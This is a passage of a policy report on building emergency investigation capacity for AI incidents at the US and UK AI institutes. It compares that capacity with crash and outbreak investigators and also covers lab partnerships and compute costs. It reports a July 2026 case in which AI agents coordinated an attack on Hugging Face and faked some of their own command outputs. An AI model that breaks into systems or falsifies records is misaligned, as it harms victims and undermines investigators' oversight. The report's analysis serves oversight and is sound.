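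The agency manages that many cases because most are small. One regional investigator often handles the crash of a private plane alone. In the year to September 2025, the aviation office issued 1,182 reports that only determined a probable cause, and six that identified wider safety problems and together led to 44 recommendations. The agency's photography and video staff travelled to eight major investigations in the same period.

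### The crash investigators' rota

The US National Transportation Safety Board sends a "go team" to major accidents. Specialists from across the agency take turns on duty, when they must be reachable 24 hours a day. A senior investigator leads the team, and each specialist covers a defined subject. For a plane crash, these are usually flight operations, the aircraft's structure, engines, other systems, air traffic control, weather, the crew's performance and the passengers' chances of survival. Major deployments add a board member to speak for the team, a press officer and someone to help the families, bringing the team to 12 people. A 24-hour response centre collects the first reports and supports the deployment.

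The National Transportation Safety Board's standing teams respond quickly. When a door panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, investigators were examining the aircraft in Portland, Oregon, within 22 hours, according to Featherston and Sterman's *Fly By*. After the collision over Washington in January 2025, the board announced its investigation just after midnight and expected people on the scene overnight, according to VPM's *The National Transportation Safety Board has launched an investigation* (2025).

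The final report takes much longer. The NTSB tells journalists on its *Media Resources* page to expect one in one to two years, and the Alaska Airlines report took 536 days. The board can issue safety recommendations, including urgent ones, at any point before then, but these can also take a long time. In June 2025 it made an urgent recommendation about smoke entering Boeing cockpits, 18 months after the bird strike that prompted the inquiry.

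Even the NTSB is short of staff. Congress wants it to have 445 employees, and the agency says about a quarter of its workforce could retire within a year. Earlier in 2025, it had 427 employees and almost 1,250 active investigations, or about three per employee, as Ewing reported in the aviation magazine *Flying*.

### Trainee investigators at the CDC

The Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS), part of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), relies on trainees. Since 1951 it has taken in a class of doctors, scientists, veterinarians and nurses each year for a two-year posting. Recent classes have had roughly 50 to 80 officers, so about 100 to 160 are serving at any time. After a short course, they work at the CDC or in a state or local health department, where they monitor diseases and carry out studies until they are needed to investigate an outbreak.

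The CDC usually needs an invitation from a state or foreign government before it sends a team, much as AISI needs a company's consent. Officers travel within days of the invitation, work on site for one to three weeks under an experienced epidemiologist, and give local officials their first findings before going home. The CDC counted about 4,500 of these investigations between 1946 and 2005, or about 75 a year.

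An AI institute could learn from the EIS that trainees can do a lot of an investigation if a few experienced people design it and check the results. A training scheme also builds a reserve of former trainees. Thousands of people have served as EIS officers, and many now run the health departments that ask the CDC for help. If AISI trained five fellows a year, after six years it would have 30 former fellows who had already worked on its investigations.

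### The chemical and cyber boards

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates explosions and leaks at industrial plants, is the closest of these bodies to CAISI in size. It has had about 40 to 50 staff and a budget of $14 million a year. Companies report roughly 100 serious accidents to it annually, but it can study only a few in depth.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board has often opened more investigations than it could finish. By 2022 more than a dozen were overdue, and its report on the June 2019 explosion at a Philadelphia refinery came out in October 2022. For part of that period, only one of the board's five seats was filled. It later cleared the backlog, but in 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the agency, which probably made it harder to recruit staff.

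The Cyber Safety Review Board had almost no permanent staff. Joe Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work in February 2022 with 15 members from government and industry, who kept their regular jobs. Its chair came from the Department of Homeland Security and its deputy chair from Google. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency provided support. In almost three years the board published three reports, each of which took five to eight months.

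One of the US Cyber Safety Review Board's three reviews, on a Chinese break-in to Microsoft's email service, shows what part-time experts can do. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, but Microsoft cooperated, and after repeated questions from the board it corrected a public account of how the hackers might have stolen one of its keys. Because the members had other jobs, they were easy to recruit but also easy to dismiss, and in January 2025 the new administration dismissed them while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies.

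The table compares the four bodies. The NTSB's figures are recent, while those for the other three are approximate and cover their typical years.

| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Cases a year | Time to deploy | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | 416 | $145 million | Over 1,300 domestic, about 450 foreign | Hours | 1 to 2 years |
| Epidemic Intelligence Service | 100 to 160 officers | Part of the CDC's training budget | About 75 | Days | First findings in 1 to 3 weeks |
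| Chemical Safety Board | 40 to 50 | $14 million | A handful in depth | A day or two | 1 to 3 years or more |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | 15 part-time members | None of its own | One | Did not deploy | 5 to 8 months |

### The Hugging Face investigation

The nearest AI equivalent is a small private investigation of the July 2026 attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 29 July OpenAI said that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

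OpenAI invited a team of three people, two from METR and one from Redwood on contract to METR. They had planned one two-day visit but worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits (18 person-days on site), and wrote and revised their findings between visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, nearly 60% of what CAISI would have for compute in a year on a $10 million budget.

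On the first visit, the team started with about 80 transcripts, which are records of an agent's reasoning and actions, and part of the message board the agents had used to coordinate. OpenAI then handed over 200 more transcripts and the full board of 1.2 million entries, but the board came late on the last day. By the third visit, in mid-August, the team had about 1,300 transcripts.

They also checked whether the data was complete, and a government team should do the same. On the second visit, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. With the final set of transcripts, the team traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact actions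 that produced them.

Wijk and colleagues were open about the limits of their work:

- OpenAI set the dates they could examine. Both sides agreed on seven questions, which left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's fixes would work.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information. The team said that, except where they noted it, nothing important to their conclusions had gone.
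- They could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.
- They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset.
- There was far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack, and the team could not rule out that it had misled them.

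They added that they had not wanted to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this had affected some of their judgements in drafting. They stood by their conclusions, but the admission matters because an investigator who depends on being invited to future cases has a reason to be lenient.

### What an AI institute could copy

The Hugging Face case is a good argument for agreeing on access in advance. The team reached its agreement eight days after OpenAI's disclosure and 16 days after the last serious attack. It proposed a fuller set of data on 3 August and received something close to it on 15 August. OpenAI said collecting everything would take much longer, so some of the delay was unavoidable, but the two sides could have settled the legal terms and the list of records before anything went wrong.

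U.S. airlines must tell the NTSB about an accident immediately. Under the NTSB's party system, companies may not withhold relevant information, and each must name a coordinator with the authority to answer requests quickly. AISI and CAISI could ask for much of this in their voluntary agreements with AI companies, including a named contact, a promise to preserve records from the first hour, and a deadline for the company to propose redactions.

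AI institutes should also be able to separate investigation from blame. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* explains that the board looks only for the probable cause of an accident, and that the police or the FBI take the lead if the accident turns out to be a crime. The board doesn't regulate airlines, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so engineers can speak to it more freely. An AI institute that doesn't want to regulate is well placed to offer the same terms, but it would need a law to keep its findings out of court.

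NTSB specialists and EIS officers do ordinary work between emergencies and set it aside when they are called, so a standing team need not involve the idle time that budget officials will like least. Being ready delays some of that work but adds little expense, though such teams are also easy to cut in a quiet year. In February 2025, many EIS officers expected to lose their jobs in the federal cuts, before officials changed course.

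### Where the comparison breaks down

Crash investigators can take charge of the wreckage, but the evidence in an AI case sits on the company's servers, where staff may destroy some of it during an ordinary repair. On 6 July, two days before the agents in the Hugging Face case set up their main message board, OpenAI replaced the software that earlier agents had been misusing, and this erased the older messages.

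An AI system under investigation can also alter the record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked the output of some of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes they found were small and obvious, but flight recorders don't fake data. An investigator would want logs from a part of the company's network that the model could not reach, and would have to ask for them before the incident.

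An airline can ground a plane, but an AI model may still be serving millions of customers or, as in the power-grid scenario, defending something that can't go without it. The team would then have to advise on whether to switch the model off before the team understood the cause, a question the NTSB leaves to regulators. Shutting a model away can also prevent outside testing, as it did when METR and Redwood couldn't test the main model. A company could instead keep a sealed copy for investigators. Unlike crash investigators, they could then put the same model in the same situation a hundred times and see how often it did the same thing.

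The NTSB's timetable would not work either. At AISI's estimated pace, the cyber tasks that models can complete would become about thirteen times as long in the 536 days the Alaska Airlines report took. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of an AI incident could take weeks or months, and has suggested narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts. It seems better to do as EIS investigators do and leave first findings before going home, then write a longer report for the cases that deserve it.

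### Rotas for institutes of 25 and 100

If each member of a go team is on call one week in four, every role needs four people who can do it. A 12-person team would then need 48 people, about twice CAISI's whole staff.

An AI team can be smaller, since METR and Redwood managed with three people. A body with 25 staff could keep three roles on call: a lead investigator, someone to test the model, and someone to handle logs and security. A body with 100 staff could split logs and security into two roles and add someone to deal with ministers and other agencies, for five roles in total. The table assumes that people on call do a fifth less of their ordinary work that week, and that everyone on the rota trains for ten days a year.

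| | Body of 25 | Body of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Roles on call | 3 | 5 |
| Turn on call | One week in four | One week in six |
| People on the rota | 12 | 30 |
| Share of all staff | 48% | 30% |
| Work lost to being on call | 0.6 person-years | 1.0 person-years |
| Work lost to training | 0.5 person-years | 1.4 person-years |
| Total cost of readiness | About 5% of staff time | About 2% of staff time |

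Under IFP's cost model, the smaller body's rota would cost about $520,000 a year, compared with $1.4 million for a reserve of 30 outsiders. The two serve different purposes. A rota adds no staff, but it gets the first few people working on the first day and gives any outsiders someone to report to.

Neither CAISI nor AISI should try to run a response centre like the NTSB's on its own. A desk staffed around the clock needs 8,760 hours of work a year. Someone who works 220 eight-hour days supplies 1,760, so one desk takes five people, or a fifth of the smaller body's staff. CAISI would do better to have an agency that already runs a watch desk, such as CISA, take the first call and alert CAISI's on-call staff member. AISI could ask the NCSC to do the same. Live monitoring of an institute's own tests, which AISI lacked in July, could page the same person.

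The smaller rota is most vulnerable in the lead investigator role, which needs four people who could run an inquiry inside a company. If one resigned, the other three would each be on call every third week. The NTSB eases a similar problem by sending its weather, human performance and survival specialists to accidents of every kind. An AI institute could likewise use the same log analysts for cyber and biological cases and change only the model tester. Keeping another type of specialist permanently on call, such as a biologist, would add four people to the smaller rota and six to the larger one.

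Investigations take far more staff time than readiness does. A three-person team that worked full-time on a case for four weeks and then half-time on the report for eight would use 120 person-days. Four such cases a year would take about 9% of the smaller body's staff time, and ten would take 22%, on top of its ordinary testing. Limiting the number of cases and publishing the criteria for choosing them would help it avoid a backlog like the Chemical Safety Board's.

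Cases also overlap. If four a year arrived at random, the chance of another beginning during a four-week investigation would be about 26%. With eight a year, it would be 46%. The real risk is probably higher, because AI incidents seem to come in clusters, as they did in the summer of 2026. The larger body could put a second team of five on backup call and still have four people left for each role if both teams went out. After sending its first team, the smaller one would have nine people left on its rota, who would also be testing the next model. For a second case, it would probably have to send one person to work alongside another body's team.

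## National laboratories and universities as extra capacity

If CAISI had to send an investigator to work with another body's team, that team would probably come from the Department of Energy. The department has 17 national laboratories and about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff (Jamison, *The Genesis Mission*, 2026). The ten laboratories that do mostly open research have 28,445 staff and a combined operating budget of $9.8 billion, almost a thousand times CAISI's allocation (*2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission*, 2026).

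Three other national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons. They have many people with security clearances, buildings and computers approved for classified work, and specialists in weapons, biology and cyberattacks, which are the resources CAISI is least able to acquire.

A few laboratory teams already test AI systems. Lawrence Livermore opened a testbed in April 2026 for models that help run the electricity grid (U.S. Department of Energy, *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed*, 2026). Sandia tests AI in simulated energy networks (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*). Staff at Oak Ridge's centre for AI security use a tool called Lantern to study attacks on AI systems (GovCIO Media & Research, *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*). In the power-grid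 scenario, CAISI should call these three teams before looking for outside experts.

### The 2024 memorandum

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with NIST governs CAISI's work with the laboratories and divides it by subject. The Department of Energy leads all tests of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. CAISI leads unclassified tests of most other dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Both test for chemical and biological weapons risks, but the Department of Energy handles the classified tests. CAISI also negotiates both agencies' access to AI companies' models.

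The department promises its "best effort" to give CAISI time on its supercomputers and classified cloud systems. It can also brief CAISI's staff on classified results if they have clearances and a need to know.

The memorandum would be a weak basis for a surge because it isn't legally binding and provides for no exchange of money or staff. Laboratory employees take part only at the Department of Energy's direction, so CAISI cannot call them up. Either side can leave with 30 days' notice, and the memorandum expires in August 2029 unless both sides renew it. One of the two coordinators it names, Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in early 2025. Officials can replace a coordinator by written notice, and they should make sure they have done so before a crisis.

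Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories, shows what such specialists can contribute. From April 2024, the agency's experts tested whether Anthropic's Claude models would reveal dangerous nuclear information. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that staff without security clearances could read, which the company used to build a filter for nuclear conversations. It announced the filter in August 2025, 16 months after testing began. An emergency would not allow that much time, but officials could use the same method to turn secret knowledge into instructions that a company's engineers can follow.

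### TRAINS

In November 2024 the US institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which CAISI still chairs. Its first members were the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members jointly develop tests and assess risks.

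In May 2026, CAISI, which had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that make the taskforce more useful. Evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests, which can take place in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. In an emergency involving one of these companies, a biologist from a national laboratory could therefore join the work without a new negotiation over access.

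But TRAINS is a network of representatives, not a team on call. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent two people, an applied research psychologist and the head of its generative AI programme (PNNL, 2024). If all ten laboratories sent two people, and each could spend half their time on a 14-day crisis, they would supply 140 person-days, a third of the invented workload for the power-grid scenario. The representatives would be more useful for identifying which of their colleagues to call.

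The TRAINS taskforce's role in cyber testing has probably shrunk since Trump's June executive order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of classified cyber tests. They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't mention the Department of Energy. The NSA and CISA also belong to TRAINS, so some of the same people may work in both groups. TRAINS is likely to matter most for nuclear, chemical and biological cases, where no one has set up a rival process.

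### The Genesis Mission

The laboratories' main AI project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade. By July 2026 it had 33 official challenges, including faster design of weapons components, and 20 agencies had committed more than $5 billion (FedScoop, *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*, 2026). Oak Ridge leads nine of the mission's 300 projects and contributes to 32 others, according to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*. Nearly all this work uses AI to study other subjects, such as water supplies or reactors.

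NIST joined in August 2026. It will run two projects, each lasting two years, through centres operated by MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. One is on using AI to manufacture drones, and the other is on AI agents that detect cyberattacks on infrastructure and repair the damage. NIST does not mention CAISI in its announcement. It had earlier awarded MITRE $20 million to set up the two centres (NIST), twice what CAISI receives in a year. The infrastructure team could help in a grid emergency, but its job is to build defences, not to investigate a failed model.

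Genesis does give laboratory scientists more experience with frontier models. More than 1,000 of them, from nine laboratories, tried models on problems from their own fields, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026). OpenAI is also paying for about 2,000 Genesis researchers, some of them at universities, to use its coding tools. It has installed reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer that all the weapons laboratories share. Scientists who use these systems every day would need less coaching in a crisis, but using a model for chemistry does little to prepare them to find a backdoor in it.

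The company's generosity creates a conflict of interest, because a laboratory whose researchers rely on free access might hesitate to publish damaging findings about the provider. Industry has promised Genesis $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Close partnerships also make any theft of intellectual property more damaging, a concern raised in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

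Funding is limited even for Genesis. Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Suresh Garimella, who chairs a departmental advisory group on Genesis, cited the Hugging Face attack in August when he asked Congress for at least $3 billion a year from fiscal 2028 (Washington Examiner 2026, *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response*). He wanted the money for supercomputers, data and research teams, and did not propose an emergency team.

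### British defence and security laboratories

Britain's closest equivalent is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research body, which had about 5,000 staff in 2025. Its scientists at Porton Down in Wiltshire study chemical and biological weapons. In February 2025 the government said AISI would work with Dstl to assess the risks of frontier AI. AISI, Dstl, GCHQ and several universities are also partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched in November 2024 with about £8 million. The laboratory funds research on AI in cyber conflict, and its academics are another source of specialists.

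AISI's most tested partner is the National Cyber Security Centre, whose staff helped with the repairs after the July incident and with AISI's hardest range. The two bodies therefore already know how to work together. There is much less public evidence about how AISI works with Dstl, partly because much of the subject is secret.

British departments cannot sign legally binding contracts with each other, because in law they are all part of the Crown. They use memoranda of understanding instead, which ministers can quickly override. If AISI wanted ten Dstl biologists and the Ministry of Defence refused, the Prime Minister could settle the matter in the Cabinet committee he chairs. CAISI would have to take a similar dispute through the Commerce and Energy departments to the White House.

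### Universities, nonprofits and federally funded centres

CAISI's widest network is a consortium that NIST launched in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory share staff, equipment and data with a partner but not pay it. CAISI can therefore sign up many partners at little expense, but none of them has to drop other work when CAISI needs help.

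These agreements can also be slow to produce results. CAISI announced one with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, in February 2025, but their first joint test did not appear until October 2026 (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). It consists of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale ran it on about 30 models and found that even those that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it. CAISI could now run this test on a new model in an emergency, which is more useful than a promise of help from Scale's staff. Scale also has its own conflict of interest, since Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025.

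NIST lists another such agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit whose software lets researchers analyse data without seeing the raw records. The software could be useful if a company refused to hand over its logs but allowed outsiders to run agreed searches on them.

AISI funds its academic partners. The 60 alignment projects it announced in February 2026 share up to £27 million, an average of up to £450,000 each. In April 2025, nearly six months after applications opened in October 2024, it named the winners of 20 smaller grants, worth up to £200,000 each, for research on making society more resilient to AI. The government moved faster when it built the original taskforce, which recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge in its first 11 weeks, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

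American agencies also sponsor federally funded research and development centres, which private organisations run under long-term agreements. MITRE and RAND each operate several, and many of their staff have security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that four defence-sponsored centres, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and one run by MITRE, check the government's classified AI assessments. The centres would be independent of AI companies because their sponsors restrict outside work. But those restrictions would make it harder for CAISI to use them, since the Defense Department would have to agree first.

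The Commerce Department sponsors only one such centre, a cybersecurity centre that MITRE runs for NIST. In a cyber emergency, NIST could give it new work under the existing contract, which makes it CAISI's best prospect among these centres. But its staff specialise in security, and few of the centres evaluate frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* therefore calls for a new Commerce centre devoted to AI. The new centre could pay staff more than a federal agency can, but recent centres took about 18 months to set up, so one announced in December 2026 would probably open in mid-2028.

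### How British scientists organised virus sequencing

In March 2020 British scientists set up a national network to read the coronavirus's genetic code and track how it spread and changed. About 20 of them met in London on 11 March to plan it. On 23 March the government announced £20 million for the COVID-19 Genomics UK Consortium, which joined universities, the Wellcome Sanger Institute and the four national public health agencies. The consortium had sequenced more than 100,000 virus samples by the end of the year. In December its data helped scientists identify the faster-spreading Alpha variant and trace it back to samples taken in September.

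Most of what made this possible was in place before the pandemic. Several members had sequenced viruses together during the Ebola and Zika epidemics, and had published a method for sequencing the new coronavirus in January. Universities already had the sequencing machines, and an existing shared computing system for microbial genetics gave everyone one place to put results. The funders paid for a network instead of asking each laboratory to compete for a grant, which would have taken months. Lockdown also stopped much ordinary research, which freed people to help.

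AISI already has a common method in Inspect, and it knows academics through its 60 alignment projects. It has no equivalent of the virus samples that hospitals already had and could send to any laboratory, because academics could test an unreleased model only if the company agreed. Universities would also be open as usual, so lecturers would have much less spare time during term than geneticists had in April 2020.

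### What could move within days

The table compares the main arrangements. The times are estimates for a crisis in which senior officials support the request.

| Source of help | Terms | Who must agree | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAINS members | Their own agencies pay; no binding duty to help | Their agencies | Days |
| Other Energy laboratory staff | CAISI pays the full cost | Department of Energy | Weeks, or days with an agreement already signed |
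| MITRE's cybersecurity centre | Order under NIST's contract | NIST | Days to weeks |
| Centres with other sponsors, including RAND's | Sponsor limits outside work | The sponsor | Weeks |
| CAISI's consortium and research partners | No government payment | Each partner | Days, for volunteers |
| AISI's grant holders | Grant pays for one agreed project | AISI, the university and the researcher | Weeks |
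| Dstl and the National Cyber Security Centre | Memorandum between departments | Officials or ministers | Days |

The arrangements that can start fastest depend on goodwill, which will be scarce if the laboratories are busy. The Department of Energy would probably release grid specialists to help with an attack on the grid, because protecting it is part of the department's job. It would have less reason to release them to help with a fault in a model that banks use. Before it lends staff to another agency for payment, it must be satisfied that the work won't interfere with its own programmes.

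A paid agreement signed in advance would make help more reliable and would cost little until CAISI used it. Ten laboratory scientists would cost about $192,000 for a fortnight, assuming each costs $500,000 a year with overheads. That is more than a fifth of what CAISI would have for contracts in a year on a $10 million budget.

AISI could add a similar option to its grants. If 12 of its 60 alignment teams had skills useful in an emergency, it could pay each £30,000 a year to promise two weeks' work when called. That would cost £360,000 a year, or about 0.5% of its annual budget. The universities would have to agree to cover the teams' teaching, and AISI should run one practice call a year to check whether they do.

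Foreign academics would be the hardest to use. Most could not get a clearance in time, and American export controls can bar them from working with controlled technology even inside the United States. The Commerce Department applied such controls to two Anthropic models in June 2026. An institute could still offer a bounty open to foreign academics, much as AISI offered one to outsiders in November 2024 for new tests of dangerous abilities. If the faulty model were public, anyone could search for the prompt that triggered the fault, and the institute's staff would only have to check the answers.

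## Compute for testing and for emergencies

Checking answers from outsiders takes compute because the model has to be run again. The institutes do not own most of the compute they use. When AISI tests a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the model stays on machines the company owns or rents, and AISI's software sends it requests. AISI supplies the rest of the test, such as the simulated network the model tries to break into.

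According to DSIT, AISI had access agreements with the major developers by March 2026. Each developer still decides how many requests a tester may send, what they cost and when to stop answering them. In an emergency, a developer might want the machines that serve those requests for its own investigation.

An institute can copy an open-weight model onto hardware it controls, so no company can take the model away. Staff can also study the model's inner workings, which they would probably need to do to find a backdoor, or retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. In July 2026 AISI published tests of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and planned to test Kimi K3 the same way once Moonshot AI released the weights. A stolen model would need similar testing, on machines with no internet connection.

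### The machines the institutes can use

Britain's main public machine for this work is Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips that opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. It belongs to the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers that researchers share. AISI has priority access, which puts it near the front of the queue but doesn't give it a fixed share. In a crisis, somebody would have to decide whether to stop other researchers' jobs.

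AISI would need only a small part of Isambard-AI to study one model. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would take up 1,000 gigabytes. Each chip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so 11 chips could just hold the weights, and 16 would leave some memory for running the model. AISI could run 17 copies at once on 272 chips, or 5% of the machine.

CAISI's compute is less secure. It would have about $680,000 a year to spend on it if IFP's percentages were applied to a $10 million budget, and the Department of Energy has promised its "best effort" to find time on the laboratories' supercomputers. Neither guarantees CAISI a machine in a particular week. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a new centre will help researchers get computing power, but the centre is meant for developing AI in normal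 times.

### Small test budgets hide what models can do

An institute also has to decide how much compute to give each test. Testers count a model's work in tokens, which are pieces of text a few characters long. An AI agent's model rereads the record of its work at each step, so total token use grows much faster than the number of steps. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens to the record at each step would take about 70 steps to use 2.5 million tokens, which AISI has used as the standard cap for its shorter cyber tasks.

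Testing under that cap misses much of what models can do, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a briefing from early July 2026. Models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, with less than 30 million. AISI also estimated the length of the longest task a leading model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from about two hours to about 14.

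The cap also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Its earlier estimate that task lengths double every 4.7 months used the lower cap. If the 60% applied to that figure, task lengths would double about every three months, and new test ranges would go out of date even sooner.

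Extra tokens let an agent explore, notice its mistakes and try again. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidence beyond hacking. It reports tests of six models on public benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, along with AISI's cyber results. Each model tried each task five times in each of two versions of the test, with no limit on the number of answers it could submit. The model learned whether each answer was right in only one version. Newer models generally gained more from large compute budgets than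 older ones.

However, more compute didn't help everywhere. On difficult medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. In the cyber tests, models also got feedback when they succeeded, which makes it easier to keep trying. That seems fair for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but it would be less fair for designing a biological weapon, where feedback is slow and a mistake can be expensive.

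AISI has a good reason to keep the low cap for some purposes, because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a limit or compare them with older ones. The cap helps AISI measure a trend, but results under the cap are a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) described the danger for policymakers that low-budget tests could distort decisions about whether to release a model. In an emergency, the risk would be greatest on the first day, when officials want an answer within hours. Staff can report a dangerous ability as soon as a quick, low-budget test finds one, but they learn much less from a test that finds nothing, and should then tell ministers how many tokens the model was given.

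### Tasks, repeats and cost per run

A single run is cheap even with a large token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that with a cap of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Testers spend far more in total because they need many tasks and several attempts at each.

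Larger token budgets also bring diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If the pattern continued, reaching 50% would take about 13 times as many tokens as reaching 30%.

The cost of a set of tests is the number of tasks times the number of repeats times the cost of a run. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, AISI's cyber suite had 71 short tasks, with five attempts at each. AISI also gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at its cyber range. The table uses these numbers for an ordinary test of one new model. It prices each range attempt at $168, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

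The crisis column is hypothetical. It assumes that staff have to test ten similar models in three versions each: with safeguards on, with safeguards off, and with the company's proposed fix.

| | Ordinary test | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Models × versions | 1 | 30 |
| Short cyber tasks | 71 | 71 |
| Attempts at each task | 5 | 20 |
| Cost of short tasks at $10 a run | $3,550 | $426,000 |
| Range attempts for each version | 10 | 20 |
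| Cost of range attempts at $168 each | $1,680 | $100,800 |
| **Total runs** | **365** | **43,200** |
| **Total cost** | **$5,230** | **$526,800** |

Compute for the crisis costs about 100 times as much as compute for the ordinary test. It would use 77% of the $680,000 that CAISI might have for compute in a year, but only about 0.6% of AISI's annual budget. The assumed crisis bill is not far from the $400,000 of computing credits that the Hugging Face investigators used. If every short run cost $60, the total would be about $2.7 million, roughly four years of CAISI's compute money.

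Test costs vary widely. Researchers who ran agents 21,730 times on nine public benchmarks spent about $40,000, or less than $2 a run, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). But a single pass through GAIA, one of those benchmarks, could cost $2,829 with a frontier model.

Request limits and the length of individual runs might constrain an institute more than money does. If the average run took four hours, an institute that wanted all 43,200 results within a week would have to keep about 1,000 runs going at once. A company that normally limits each customer's requests would have to lift that limit. Adding machines also doesn't shorten a single long run, such as GPT-6 Astra's 42-hour attempts at Zero Energy.

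Testers can reduce the bill by ending a set of runs once the estimate is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced optstop, a free tool that does this. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs. A 57% saving would reduce the crisis bill to about $230,000, but the saving would probably be smaller in practice because optstop has less to cut when staff plan only a few repeats.

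Stopping early is also risky when the fault is rare, so the tool requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time. If a fault appears in one run out of 100, five attempts would have only a 5% chance of showing it. Staff would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. At $10 each, those attempts would cost $3,000 for one task, so an institute can afford to search for a rare fault if it already knows which task to test.

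### Five days in March 2020

The best-known precedent for finding compute in an emergency is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. In early March 2020, American agencies, universities and companies were offering supercomputers to scientists studying the coronavirus, each through its own scheme. Dario Gil, then the director of IBM Research, wanted a single place where researchers could ask to use any of these machines. On 17 March he took the idea to Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer.

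Kratsios gave the job to Jake Taylor, a physicist at the White House science office. Taylor, who tells the story in the Belfer Center's *Research Communities*, had recently spent three years building a similar partnership for quantum technology, but he had about five days to build this one. He thinks it was possible because his office had already worked with most of the country's supercomputing leaders on a national strategy, so they trusted each other.

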